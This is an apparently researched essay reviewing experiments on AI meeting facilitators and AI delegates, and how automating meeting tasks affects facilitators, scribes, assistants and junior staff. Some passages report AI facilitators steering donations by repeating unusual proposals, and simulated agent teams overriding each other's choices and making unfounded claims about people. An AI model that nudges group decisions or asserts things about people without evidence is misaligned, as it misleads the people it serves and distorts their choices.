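| All three, after pooling | 4 | 3 | 3 | A |

If the members vote immediately, each candidate gets one vote, but if they first share everything they know, A wins. Groups often fail because they keep discussing facts everybody already has, because quiet members never mention theirs, or because people settle on an early favourite. A facilitator could help with all of these problems without knowing anything about the candidates, so the task is a good test of process intervention.

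### More facts, but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event from three fictional cities, each described by ten facts. If each good fact adds a point and each bad fact subtracts one, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the researchers distributed the facts among the members so that Myloria looked best to each of them.

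Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message urging them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. Both kinds of facilitator had the same core instructions, to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities.

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39 per cent of the groups without help. One likely reason is that GPT-4o addressed a particular member in 68 per cent of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25 per cent of theirs. Almost a quarter of the human facilitators never did.

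The groups with help made no better decisions. Among groups without help, 31 per cent chose Eldoron, compared with 21 per cent of those that saw the message, 30 per cent of those with a human facilitator and 23 per cent of those with GPT-4o. These differences could easily be due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues sized the experiment to detect a change in information sharing, not in decisions, but it was still large enough to make a big benefit unlikely. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4o compared with no help runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better.

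In 63 per cent of the groups with GPT-4o, the facts that members mentioned favoured Eldoron overall, so most of these groups did not fail for lack of facts. The information researcher Alan Dennis described the problem in 1996: "you can lead a group to information, but you can't make it think". Everyone had initially preferred Myloria, and facts about Myloria were more strongly associated with the final choice than facts about the other cities. A review of 24 earlier studies found that groups do much better when every member has all the facts from the start.

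The untrained human facilitators did not improve decisions either, so the result does not show that people facilitate better than AI. The human facilitators each sent an average of nine messages of about nine words.

### A large gain with GPT-5

Córdova and colleagues' experiment on hiring a professor had a much better result. They randomly assigned 138 groups to a shared AI facilitator that wrote to everyone, to private facilitators that each advised one member, or to no facilitator. The facilitators used GPT-5, which sent a summary, a nudge or a challenge to the consensus only when it had rated that message above 70 out of 100 for usefulness.

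Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6 per cent) chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5 per cent) for each kind of facilitator. The size of the benefit is uncertain, as the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio, with both kinds combined, runs from 1.3 (a slight improvement) to 5.6 (a large one). The researchers also excluded 42 groups because at least one member did not cast a final vote, which could distort the comparison if facilitation affected who dropped out.

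A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for candidate A, so the measure combines good judgement with agreement. Facilitation clearly increased agreement. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with either kind of facilitator as without one. An invented example shows how much this could matter. If 60 per cent of groups without help agree, and half of those choose A, the success rate is 30 per cent. If a facilitator raises agreement to 86 per cent, which is about four times the odds, and half of those groups still choose A, the success rate is 43 per cent. That is an increase of 13 percentage points, a little over half of the real gain, without any improvement in judgement.

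The detailed results partly fit this explanation. Among groups in which at most one member had seen enough by the end of the discussion to have a clear reason to prefer A, 25 of 56 with AI chose A unanimously, compared with 6 of 28 without it. The gap was smaller in groups where all three members had seen enough (23 of 31 with AI, 9 of 15 without). One well-informed member may have persuaded the other two, which is what a good discussion should achieve. Or the facilitator may have made people readier to agree on somebody, and A may have benefited because one member had favoured A from the start.

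### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in many ways besides the model:

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing | Every 90 seconds, and when a member addressed it | When the system judged that it would help |
| Interventions | Requests to share, running summaries | Summaries, nudges, challenges to the consensus |
| Group | Five people, ten minutes | Three people, at least five minutes |
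| Starting favourites | The same wrong city for everyone | A different candidate for each member, one of them right |
| How to judge the options | Left to the members | Count the exceptional ratings |
| Bonus for a right answer | None | $1.50 each |
| Counted as correct | A majority chose the best option | All members voted for the best option |
| Correct without help | 31% | 33% |
| Correct with AI | 23% | 57% |

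The facilitator's design probably explains some of the difference. GPT-4o posted about 79 words every 90 seconds whatever the group was doing, and some participants complained of repetition or of feeling rushed. GPT-5 could wait until it had something useful to add, and its instructions limited it to 75 words. It could also argue for a rival option when the group was about to decide. That might have helped the groups choosing a city, since none of their members initially favoured Eldoron.

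The task probably matters at least as much. People who disagree at the start have a reason to compare what they know, and the hiring groups also knew exactly how to turn ratings into a decision. GPT-5's summaries listed how many exceptional ratings each candidate had so far, so a complete summary would practically have given the group its answer. The shared facilitator's instructions also listed which criteria each member had private ratings on, but not the ratings themselves, so it could ask the right person about each criterion. Someone who knows a team well could often do this too, but an outside facilitator usually could not.

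So the GPT-5 result is good evidence that AI can help a group that disagrees, knows how to judge its options and mainly needs to pool its facts. A hiring panel with an agreed scoring sheet is close to such a group. A project team whose members all like the same unrealistic launch date is more like the groups that chose Myloria, where the evidence for AI is much weaker. Running both facilitators on both tasks would help separate the effect of the facilitator from the effect of the task.

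### Groups with no right answer

Most meetings deal with questions that have no answer a researcher could mark as correct. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied 879 people who discussed, in groups of three, how to divide money between charities. The groups' decisions determined how $7,200 was donated, and groups that agreed more had more influence. Each group held three five-minute discussions. In the larger of two studies, with 225 groups, one discussion had no facilitator, one had an AI that mainly summarised, and one had an AI that looked for problems such as premature agreement.

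Neither AI facilitator significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, since the median group already scored about 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the three members' shares of the conversation were no more equal with a facilitator than without one, and people wrote slightly fewer messages, 14 per discussion instead of 15.

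The facilitators did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in discussions with the problem-spotting AI than in those without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less with the summarising AI. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities a few differences could arise by chance, but these two were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. In the transcripts, when one member proposed an unusual split, the AI often repeated it in a summary. This seems to have made the split look like a serious option and given the others a number to start from.

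This makes it harder to treat process intervention as neutral. A human chair can also bias a decision by choosing what to repeat, but people may be more alert to a chair's opinions than to bias in a machine that has no opinions. A company that used the same AI in thousands of budget meetings could bias them all in the same way.

The models in the smaller study also wrote a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 539 words in a five-minute discussion, more than four times as many as the three people combined. Participants still preferred it, and the equally wordy GPT-5 mini, to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which wrote less than half as much. Customer satisfaction could therefore push developers towards facilitators that talk more, whether or not this helps the group.

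AI can also add to the substance of a discussion. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that looks for arguments nobody has made and introduces them into a chat. In two randomised experiments, it widened the range of views, even when people knew it was an AI. Such a bot could be useful to a team that agrees too easily, but it also gives its designers some say over which arguments count as missing.

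Another system, the Habermas Machine, tries to put a group's common ground into words. It writes many candidate statements, predicts how each participant would rank them and selects a winner through a simulated election. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), participants endorsed its statements more than those of human mediators, who took minutes to write what the machine produced in seconds. Finding words that opponents can accept is one of the more skilled parts of a mediator's job, so this result is a stronger sign of competition for professionals than good note-taking would be. But the system limits direct conversation between participants, and a mediator in a room also has to keep people talking to each other.

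### Knowing when to speak

Tsirmpas and colleagues found that their experts were more reluctant to step in than the language models. On 36 extracts, no expert agreed with the models' majority verdict. In the five clearest cases, people were mostly telling stories or exchanging views, which the experts would have left alone but the models would have encouraged.

In a second test in the same study, language models had to predict whether a facilitator had spoken next in a real discussion. Some predicted an intervention nearly every time, while others hardly ever did, which makes it harder to say that language models simply talk too much. A much smaller program trained on such discussions was more consistent. The researchers could also adjust the confidence level required before it recommended stepping in, much as GPT-5 needed a score above 70 in the hiring experiment. How readily a system intervenes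 therefore depends partly on a setting that its designers choose.

AI systems can also learn when not to speak. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, the system began with an empty rulebook. A language model read transcripts of facilitated conversations and participants' later comments on them, then proposed rules. Another model, which the researchers had checked against human judges, compared the old and new rulebooks at particular moments in a conversation. The system then dropped rules that did harm. Many of the final 53 rules specified when to stay silent, for example during a rapid exchange or after one member had asked another a question.

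The judging model chose the learned facilitator over the hand-written instructions at 61.4 per cent of 736 moments, counting ties as half. Rules about holding back accounted for about half of its wins. In live conversations, the learned facilitator spoke about four times instead of five, and participants' average rating for friction and anger fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale.

These live results are uncertain because the researchers tested the hand-written instructions on one set of people and the learned rules on a later set, so the groups could have differed for other reasons. With the learned facilitator, 83.8 per cent of groups agreed on a charity, compared with 88.2 per cent with the hand-written one. In a negotiation over money, 76.8 per cent reached a valid agreement with the learned facilitator, compared with 84.6 per cent. Both differences could be chance, but it is still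 possible that a quieter facilitator makes people slightly more comfortable and slightly less likely to finish the task. The study also had no groups without a facilitator, so it cannot show whether either version was better than none.

In *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings*, Khan, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of human and AI facilitation. They took 199 moments from recorded meetings in which four people, one of them playing the project manager, designed a remote control. They gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the five turns before each moment and asked it to facilitate. It wrote about 39 words on average, compared with the project managers' 24, and used slightly fewer hedging words. It strayed further than the project managers from the topics people had just been discussing on one measure, but stayed closer on another. Khan and colleagues do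 not claim that either style is better. The comparison is uneven because the project managers had taken part in the whole meeting, while the model was given only five turns at a time.

### Spoken discussions

Software can run a discussion more easily in text chat than in a meeting room. The chat shows who said what, people can't talk over each other, and they can easily scroll past a badly timed message.

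Houtti and colleagues built a virtual co-host for video meetings that tracked how long each person spoke, privately asked quiet members how the meeting was going, and alerted the host if they were unhappy. This process sent feedback about speaking time only twice in the first five sessions, so the researchers triggered it themselves in two more. One host spoke for 69 per cent of the meeting and finished in 13 minutes, about half the usual time. This host said, "I didn't feel that anybody was hogging the talking time," even after seeing the co-host's charts of who had spoken.

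The co-host changed so little about these meetings that Houtti and colleagues suspect people rated them higher because it was present, and perhaps because it asked them questions. As with the charity discussions, a company that relied on a satisfaction survey could easily overestimate what its AI facilitator achieves.

The most extensive work on spoken discussion comes from Stanford University, where researchers run Deliberative Polls, which survey participants' opinions before and after they discuss a public issue in small groups. These groups usually have human moderators, but Alice Siu, one of the organisers, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that training thousands of moderators would be too hard. She dreams of having hundreds of thousands of groups deliberate at once.

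Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving parity with human moderators*, describe a video platform that a Stanford team built to moderate group discussions. It keeps a queue of speakers, moves the group through the agenda, nudges people and lets participants help with moderation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that people rated discussions on the platform as highly as those with human moderators on several measures, including how valuable they were and whether the group considered opposing arguments.

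This is probably the best evidence that software can do a moderator's job in spoken discussion, though ratings are a weak measure. Much of what the platform does, such as timing speakers and keeping a speaking queue, doesn't require a language model. Polite strangers with a fixed agenda may need little else. A weekly project meeting is less orderly, because people interrupt each other for good reasons and the most important item may not be on the agenda.

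### Comparisons that are still missing

None of the experiments on group decisions compared AI with a trained professional facilitator. Parisi and colleagues explain that nobody would hire one for a five-minute meeting. But without that comparison, the experiments cannot show whether AI can replace the people who facilitate for a living. Including professionals would not be very expensive. A facilitator who runs 15 short sessions a day could cover 70 groups in five days, which would cost $7,500 to $15,000 at typical day rates.

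Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues compare automated and human moderation more directly in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, a study of a citizens' parliament of 671 people. Some participants met face to face with a human moderator, some online with a human moderator and some online with an automated one. The researchers measure what participants learn and how their opinions develop. These outcomes matter to a citizens' parliament, but a company that hires a facilitator usually wants a decision that its managers will carry out.

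There is also little evidence about how AI handles serious conflict. The negotiation in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* gave members unequal bargaining power, but average friction across the study's tasks was close to the bottom of the scale. Participants were strangers who would never meet again, so they didn't have to worry about grudges or promotions. AI's success there is weak evidence of how it would handle meetings where people have those worries.

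Single sessions also don't show what happens over months. A team might stop reading the AI's messages once the novelty wears off, or the system might become more useful as it learns who knows what. Córdova and colleagues also warn that groups could become less able to organise themselves without the AI.

The experiments also did not use the strongest models now available. The charity experiment used small, fast models in November 2025, and even GPT-5 is no longer new. A stronger model would probably write better summaries and notice more of what a group had overlooked. The experiments therefore understate what today's systems could do with a well-structured discussion, but they are a poor guide to how those systems would handle a boardroom quarrel.

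### Sending an AI in your place

Unlike a facilitator, a meeting delegate has to represent one person's knowledge and interests. *MEETING DELEGATE* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark built from transcripts of real meetings. About 60 per cent of the delegates' responses covered at least one of the key points they should have made. Some models spoke too readily and others held back, and many responses were irrelevant or repetitive. The models tested were GPT-4 and others of its generation, so the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest.

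In a newsletter post, Gans imagines AI delegates good enough to attend meetings for people. He would train a chatbot on recordings of his meetings, including how he persuades people, and send it in his place. If everyone did the same, the chatbots could hold the meeting among themselves in seconds and send round the minutes. Their owners could drink coffee instead, and then complain about what their colleagues had supposedly said. Gans is partly joking, and he takes the idea's plausibility as a sign that most meetings are of little use.

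His scenario would cut the time people spend in meetings far more than an AI note-taker could, but it assumes that delegates representing different people can coordinate with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something close to this with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. In its simulations, several people need the same limited resource, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. Either one AI agent serves everybody, or each person has an agent and the agents can message each other.

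One shared agent generally did better than a team of agents. With the computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, while teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent. Teams whose agents could not communicate achieved 7 per cent. As GPT-5.6 teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent.

In each food or travel scenario, one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent placing the order was almost always sent this request, but in roughly a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message arrived. Agents also changed each other's choices and made claims about people without evidence.

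More communication did not always help. In the clinic, when patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, Opus 5 agents that could message each other succeeded in 69.5 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for those that relied on shared notes and the calendar. Better procedures helped more. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on news from relatives and finish each booking before ending the call, the success rate of Opus 5 teams across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the single agent's 84.3 per cent. For the food and travel orders, the most effective simple fix was to block an agent from checking out until it had read its messages.

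These simulations involve budgets and bookings, while AI delegates in a meeting would also have to argue about goals and settle matters their owners had never considered. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a company could send everyone's AI to a meeting and get a sensible plan. A single system that knows what everyone needs, like the company model that Dorsey and Botha propose, may work better, but employees might withhold things from their employer's system that they would tell their own delegate.

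Adding another AI agent as team lead also helped with the computing budget. The lead had no work of its own and told the other agents what to prioritise. In teams of four and eight, the best-instructed leads raised the result above that of a single shared agent. So delegates still need a coordinator, but these experiments don't show that it has to be a human project manager.

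## What happens to a job when its meeting tasks are automated

When software takes over a meeting task, the effect on the person who used to do it depends on what else that person is paid to do. A project manager who no longer writes minutes still has to watch a budget and answer to a client, but a freelancer who only typed up recordings has no other service to sell. Most coordination jobs fall between these two, and the effect on them depends on how much it costs an employer to separate the task from the rest of the job, and on whether the remaining work is harder or easier than the automated task.

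### Tasks that come apart, and tasks that do not

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model a job made of two tasks. AI can either help the worker with one task or do it alone, leaving the other to a person. In a weak bundle, the tasks separate easily, so AI does one and the job narrows. Employment then falls if customers buy only a little more when the price drops. In a strong bundle, nobody can reassign one task without the other, so AI makes the worker better at the job, and the worker keeps a larger share of the revenue.

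In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano, whose earlier model treats managers as solvers of unusual problems, gives three reasons why a job's tasks are hard to separate. First, it is sometimes impossible to predict which task will come next. A customer service firm in Hangzhou has used its own AI model for two years and still needs human agents, because routine calls turn delicate and constantly switching between the AI and a person would cost too much. Second, some tasks make a worker better at others. A radiologist who has talked to the patient, for example, reads the scan more accurately. Third, when several contributions produce one result, clients and regulators want a person to blame if it goes wrong.

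The minutes of a routine meeting have hardly any of these properties. Everyone knows in advance that somebody must write them, and attendees can check them. A tense strategy day has all three, because nobody knows when a quarrel will start, a facilitator who interviewed the participants the week before will handle it better, and the client will want to ask someone why if the agreement collapses a month later. An AI host that ran only the calm parts would have to hand over to a person once a quarrel had started, when taking over is hardest.

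A strong bundle of tasks can protect pay without protecting most of the jobs. Online booking replaced travel agents' flight searches and ticketing, and the agents who stayed moved upmarket and charged planning fees. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025. Garicano presents this as a success for the part of the job that machines could not do. But employment is more than 60 per cent below its peak, and average pay may have risen partly because the worst-paid agents left.

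A worker also spends time passing a task to the next person, which *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) calls the hand-off cost. In one of its examples, a professor keeps a chore because delegating it would cost more than the professor's minutes are worth. Meetings produce many chores like this. Suppose a manager's time costs $80 an hour, an assistant's costs $30, and a follow-up email takes either of them 15 minutes. The email costs $20 if the manager writes it and $7.50 if the assistant does. But if the manager first has to spend ten minutes explaining the meeting's decisions, delegating the email costs $20.83, so she writes it herself.

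Software that was in the meeting doesn't need that explanation, so the effort of handing off the email, which kept it out of the assistant's job, does little to keep it from AI. Garicano made a broader version of this point in a July 2026 talk. According to the summary in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), he thinks the real threat to workers is unbundling. If coordination gets easier, AI will do more of the tasks and leave "only shells of jobs", which pay badly because many people can fill them. Gans likewise finds in his model of task bundling that AI can rearrange jobs without automating any task, by reducing how much context people lose when work changes hands. Good meeting software does this, so it could make tasks easier to separate from jobs throughout a company, including jobs that involve few meetings.

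Garicano expects human authority to last longer. When an electrician and a plumber need the same wall on the same day, no contract settles who goes first, so somebody has to decide and take the consequences. He calls meetings "rituals of procedural fairness", because people accept decisions they dislike if the process looks legitimate and the decider is accountable. If he is right, a company that replaced its status meetings with a dashboard would lose a way of getting decisions accepted, as well as an exchange of information. His argument suggests that the manager who makes decisions is safer from replacement than the assistant who records them. It applies to an outside facilitator only if her neutrality helps make the process look fair and people would not accept the same neutrality from software.

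### Social skill as a lower cost of working together

Facilitators help other people work together. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (Deming, 2017) models the economic value of that ability by treating teamwork as trade. Two colleagues are each better at some tasks than at others, so both gain if they specialise and exchange the results. Misunderstanding and delay waste some of the value of the exchange, and social skill in this model is the ability to reduce that waste.

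Deming derives the share of tasks that the two do not trade, and that each does separately:

**Share of tasks not traded = −ln(S₁ × S₂) ÷ θ**

S₁ and S₂ are the two workers' social skills, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means trade wastes nothing. θ measures how much their relative strengths vary from task to task. If the answer is 1 or more, the workers do not trade at all.

In Deming's model, θ measures how much colleagues differ in ability across tasks. When θ is 1, two colleagues with social skills of 0.9 fail to trade 21 per cent of their tasks, while two with skills of 0.7 fail to trade 71 per cent. The second pair might be just as clever, but each does a lot of work that the other would have done better. When θ is 2, both percentages halve, because bigger differences in ability make more trades worthwhile. Deming interprets a high θ as unpredictable, non-routine work, and predicts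 that social skill pays best there.

American data fit this account. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the labour force, while maths-heavy but less social jobs shrank by 3.3 points. Deming also compared people aged 25 to 33 who had started work in the mid-1980s with people of the same age who had started in the mid-2000s. Social skills predicted wages and full-time employment much better in the later group.

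The model treats communication as friction, so of two people who produce the same amount, the one who spends longer in meetings has the lower social skill. An AI facilitator that prevented misunderstandings would reduce this friction for everyone, which could lower the reward for social skill. If software raised S₁ × S₂ to 0.95 for any pair, both pairs above would leave only 5 per cent of tasks untraded, and the first pair would lose its advantage. But if AI mainly took over routine tasks, the remaining work would be more varied and social skill would pay better. Deming wrote that social interaction had "at least so far" proved difficult to automate. His data end before language models, so they cannot show which effect will be larger.

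### Losing the easy part of a job or the hard part

Autor and Thompson base their distinction between automating simple tasks and automating complex ones on a comparison of accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did routine work that computers could take over. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' real wages rose by 39 per cent and their employment fell by 32 per cent, while inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent and their employment rose by 175 per cent. Accounting software automated the filing and arithmetic and left clerks with the problem-solving. Stock systems and scanners automated the record-keeping and price calculations, which had been the skilled part of inventory clerks' work, and left them with counting and shelving.

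Autor and Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) tests the idea on 303 American occupations. They compared official lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They rated the expertise in a task by its vocabulary, treating rare words tied to one field as a sign of specialised knowledge. Occupations that lost easy tasks tended to rise in pay and shrink, while those that lost expert tasks tended to fall in pay and grow. In their essay on the study, Autor and Thompson report that a rise of one standard deviation in required expertise went with an 18 per cent rise in wages.

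The same task can be easy in one job and expert in another. Their example is proofreading, which is a chore for a professor and a skill for an editorial assistant. Note-taking works the same way:

| Worker | What AI takes over | Its place in that job | Predicted pay | Predicted entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional facilitator | Notes and write-ups | Easy | Higher | Harder |
| Specialist minute-taker for boards | Notes and write-ups | Expert | Lower | Easier |
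| Professional facilitator | Running the discussion | Expert | Lower | Easier |

The facilitator in the first row might work 40 hours a week, with 30 hours of planning and running meetings at $100 an hour and ten hours of notes at $30 an hour. She earns $3,300 a week, an average of $82.50 an hour. If AI takes the notes and she fills the time with more facilitation, she earns $4,000. If clients want no more facilitation than before, she works only 30 hours, so her average pay rises to $100 an hour but her weekly income falls to $3,000.

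Autor and Thompson's model largely rules out the bad outcome by assuming that the elasticity of demand for each occupation's output is above one. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks might instead have fallen because more productive clerks satisfied the demand. Demand for corporate workshops is probably less elastic than the model assumes, because attendees' time makes up much of the cost. The prediction of higher pay for facilitators is therefore less certain than the prediction that fewer beginners will enter the occupation.

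Their measure of expertise may also underrate facilitation. It is based on rare vocabulary, but somebody describing how to calm an angry meeting would use ordinary words such as "listen" and "wait", so the measure could rate this as work that anyone can do.

The effect on a job also depends on the order in which its tasks are automated. Amazon's stock systems first took over the thinking in warehouse work, and its robots may now take over much of the lifting, leaving fewer, more technical jobs. For facilitators, the order could be reversed. AI note-takers take over the easy part of their work first, which favours experienced facilitators, and capable AI hosts may later take over the hard part.

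### Less time on email, but not in meetings

The largest workplace experiment on office AI found that meetings hardly changed. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of them, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. It could summarise a video meeting, list follow-up tasks and tell a latecomer what people had discussed in the past ten minutes. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, tracked how both groups used the email, document and meeting software for six months.

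Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. For people who used it in at least half of the weeks, the cut was 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent. They answered about as many email conversations as before and did less email outside working hours.

Time in Teams meetings averaged 5.2 hours a week and did not fall, even though people used Copilot more in Teams than in any other program. The estimate for regular users is an increase of about 11 minutes, with a rough 95 per cent range from two minutes less to 24 minutes more, so a large saving is very unlikely. The only visible change was that people with Copilot access were slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early.

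Meeting time may not have fallen because people hold more meetings when meetings become more useful. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report, suggests that people might hold more brainstorming sessions once software can write everything down. Dillon and colleagues find more support for the explanation that workers can change how they handle their own inbox but need everyone's agreement to shorten a meeting. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Meeting time did not fall among workers with more such colleagues either, though even in that group only 37 per cent of close colleagues had access on average.

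The tasks that shifted to AI were reading, sorting and drafting email, and probably some note-taking, while the same workers kept everything else. The experiment did not measure job losses, and it could easily miss the people most at risk. If a manager spends three and a half hours less on her inbox, the firm may decide she no longer needs an assistant to sort it, but the assistant's lost hours would not appear in the manager's data.

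The result also comes from individuals who tried an early tool on their own. A company that gave everyone an AI facilitator and told managers to cancel their status meetings could cut meeting time much further. The firms in the experiment had made hardly any such plans, and each could buy only 300 licences.

### Developers who coordinate less

Coordination work can also shrink when AI helps with other work. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work*, studied GitHub Copilot, a separate product that suggests code to programmers. In June 2022 GitHub, a platform where people build software together, gave free access to developers who maintain its most popular open-source projects, using a secret ranking with a cut-off. Developers just above and just below the cut-off should be similar, so the researchers compared them over two years in a sample of about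 50,000 leading developers.

Coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of eligible developers' work, while project management fell by 10 points, or about a quarter. Project management here means reviewing other people's contributions, assigning problems to colleagues and organising the list of open issues. Eligible developers also worked in projects with 17 fewer collaborators, compared with a baseline of 22.

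These shares are based on counts of actions on the platform, although Eastwood describes them as shares of time in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*. By this measure, a developer who closes ten trivial issues in five minutes has done more project management than one who spends a morning settling an argument.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Free access raised the proportion of developers who ever used Copilot from about 10 to 16 per cent. Project management's average share started at about 40 per cent, so even if every one of those users had given it up entirely, the share would normally have fallen by only six or seven points. Some of the remaining drop could come from colleagues on the same project, who became eligible together, or from heavy project managers being keener to try the tool. The direction of the change is better supported, since Hoffmann and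 colleagues also found it with other statistical methods. The effects weakened in the second year, to around 2.5 per cent more coding and 8 per cent less project management.

Developers in this study seem to have coordinated less because they needed less help from each other. No AI chaired a discussion or assigned a task. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that AI could flatten hierarchies as a result. That would be a problem for a project manager whose value lies in connecting people who need help with people who can give it, because AI could reduce demand for her work without being able to do any of it. The developers themselves still did the coding and the remaining project management. The study does not measure paid hours or jobs, and many open-source maintainers are volunteers.

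Commercial project management also differs from sorting bug reports because it involves settling disputes, such as which of two clients gets an engineer next week. AI that helps the engineer write code faster doesn't settle that dispute, and may make it arise sooner.

### Interviews and medical notes

In those two studies, people kept the conversations and AI took over work around them. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported on an experiment with nearly the opposite arrangement, involving interviews with 70,000 applicants, mostly for customer service jobs in the Philippines. Some applicants spoke to a human recruiter, some to an AI voice agent, and some could choose. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and made every hiring decision.

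Applicants interviewed by AI received 12 per cent more job offers, and 17 per cent more of them were still in the job after a month. Professional recruiters had expected AI to do worse. Of the applicants given a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI.

Recruiters who had only a record of the conversation judged applicants at least as well as those who had met them, which counts against the idea that conversation and judgement form a strong bundle. If they did, meeting an applicant should improve a recruiter's judgement, just as meeting the patient helps a radiologist read the scan. However, interviews for such jobs follow a fairly standard list of questions, and the recording carries most of what the recruiter needs. A facilitator's interviews before a strategy day may be similar enough to these for AI to take them over, but the day itself is not. The recruiters still made the decisions but lost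 the hours of work they had spent interviewing. The experiment did not test whether their employer later needed fewer recruiters.

Medical scribes come closest to taking notes for a living. They sit in on a doctor's appointments and write the notes, which AI can now draft from a recording. In a 2025 trial at UCLA Health, researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or neither. Doctors given Nabla spent 9.5 per cent less time writing notes than those without AI, while Microsoft's product made no detectable difference. Doctors used each tool in only about three out of ten appointments, which limited how much time it could save.

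The doctors still had to check and sign the notes, and a saving of less than a tenth does not suggest that a clinic could manage with fewer of them. But the trial compared AI with doctors' usual practice, which for most doctors means typing. It did not compare AI with human scribes or count scribes' jobs. A scribe has much more to lose than a doctor from the same software, because it does nearly all of a scribe's work and leaves hardly any of what Garicano would call a bundle of tasks to protect the job.

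### What clients still buy separately

Freelance markets are a good place to look for unbundling because clients there can buy a single task. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares job postings on the freelance platform Upwork with what people do in ChatGPT. The researchers work for Upwork and for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

Data entry and transcription fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 per cent of postings between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, a relative drop of more than a fifth. Virtual assistance, which covers much of an administrative assistant's work, done remotely, fell from about 3.4 to 3.2 per cent. These are shares of all postings, so they would fall if other work grew faster, even if clients hired as many assistants as before. Still, one would expect the larger relative fall in transcription if it is a weak bundle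 and an assistant's mix of tasks is a stronger one.

ChatGPT is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Only 0.28 per cent of the sampled conversations involved virtual assistance, far below its share of Upwork postings. Specialised products such as AI schedulers and note-takers may have taken some of the work, but their use would not appear in ChatGPT's data. For 43 of the 63 kinds of work, share on Upwork fell if the activity was relatively common in ChatGPT and rose if it was not.

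Postings that asked for AI skills or tools combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before, and offered fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher than other postings in the same category and month. The higher budgets may partly reflect broader projects, but hourly rates were higher too. This suggests that someone who used to sell meeting minutes by the page could instead sell a finished result that includes them, such as setting up a client's whole system for tracking decisions, though a transcriber may not have the skills to do this.

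### The tasks through which people learn

Beginners often get into the room because somebody has to take notes. A junior consultant who writes up a client's strategy day hears how her senior colleague phrases a difficult question, and notices that the finance director's silence meant no. She learns the hard part of the job by being there to do the easy part. Autor asks in his lecture whether people can gain judgement without this grunt work, and refers to an "experience Catch-22". If employers want only experienced people, and AI does the work that gave beginners experience, it is unclear where the next experienced people will come from.

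Taking minutes also offset part of the cost of training junior staff. Suppose a junior's time costs $40 an hour, she attends a two-hour meeting, and her minutes save the firm $60 it would have paid someone else. Her attendance then costs the firm $20. Once software can write the minutes for $2, her attendance costs $78. She would learn just as much by attending, perhaps more if she isn't typing, but the firm now has to recognize her attendance as training and choose to pay for it, knowing she may leave for a competitor as soon as she is useful.

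AI may help junior workers in some ways and hold them back in others. In Hoffmann and colleagues' study, less able developers moved further towards coding than more able ones, and developers with free access tried about a fifth more new programming languages. Frank Nagle, one of the researchers, argued in a Fortune article that firms make a "profound strategic error" when they replace junior employees with AI. He thinks AI can help juniors build skills and take on responsibility sooner, Eastwood reports. But he also worries about a "retreat away from teamwork". A young developer who asks Copilot instead of a colleague may become a better programmer but get less practice at reviewing someone's work tactfully or settling a disagreement, which she will need to do if she ever leads a team. The study followed developers for two years, which is too short to show whether this happens.

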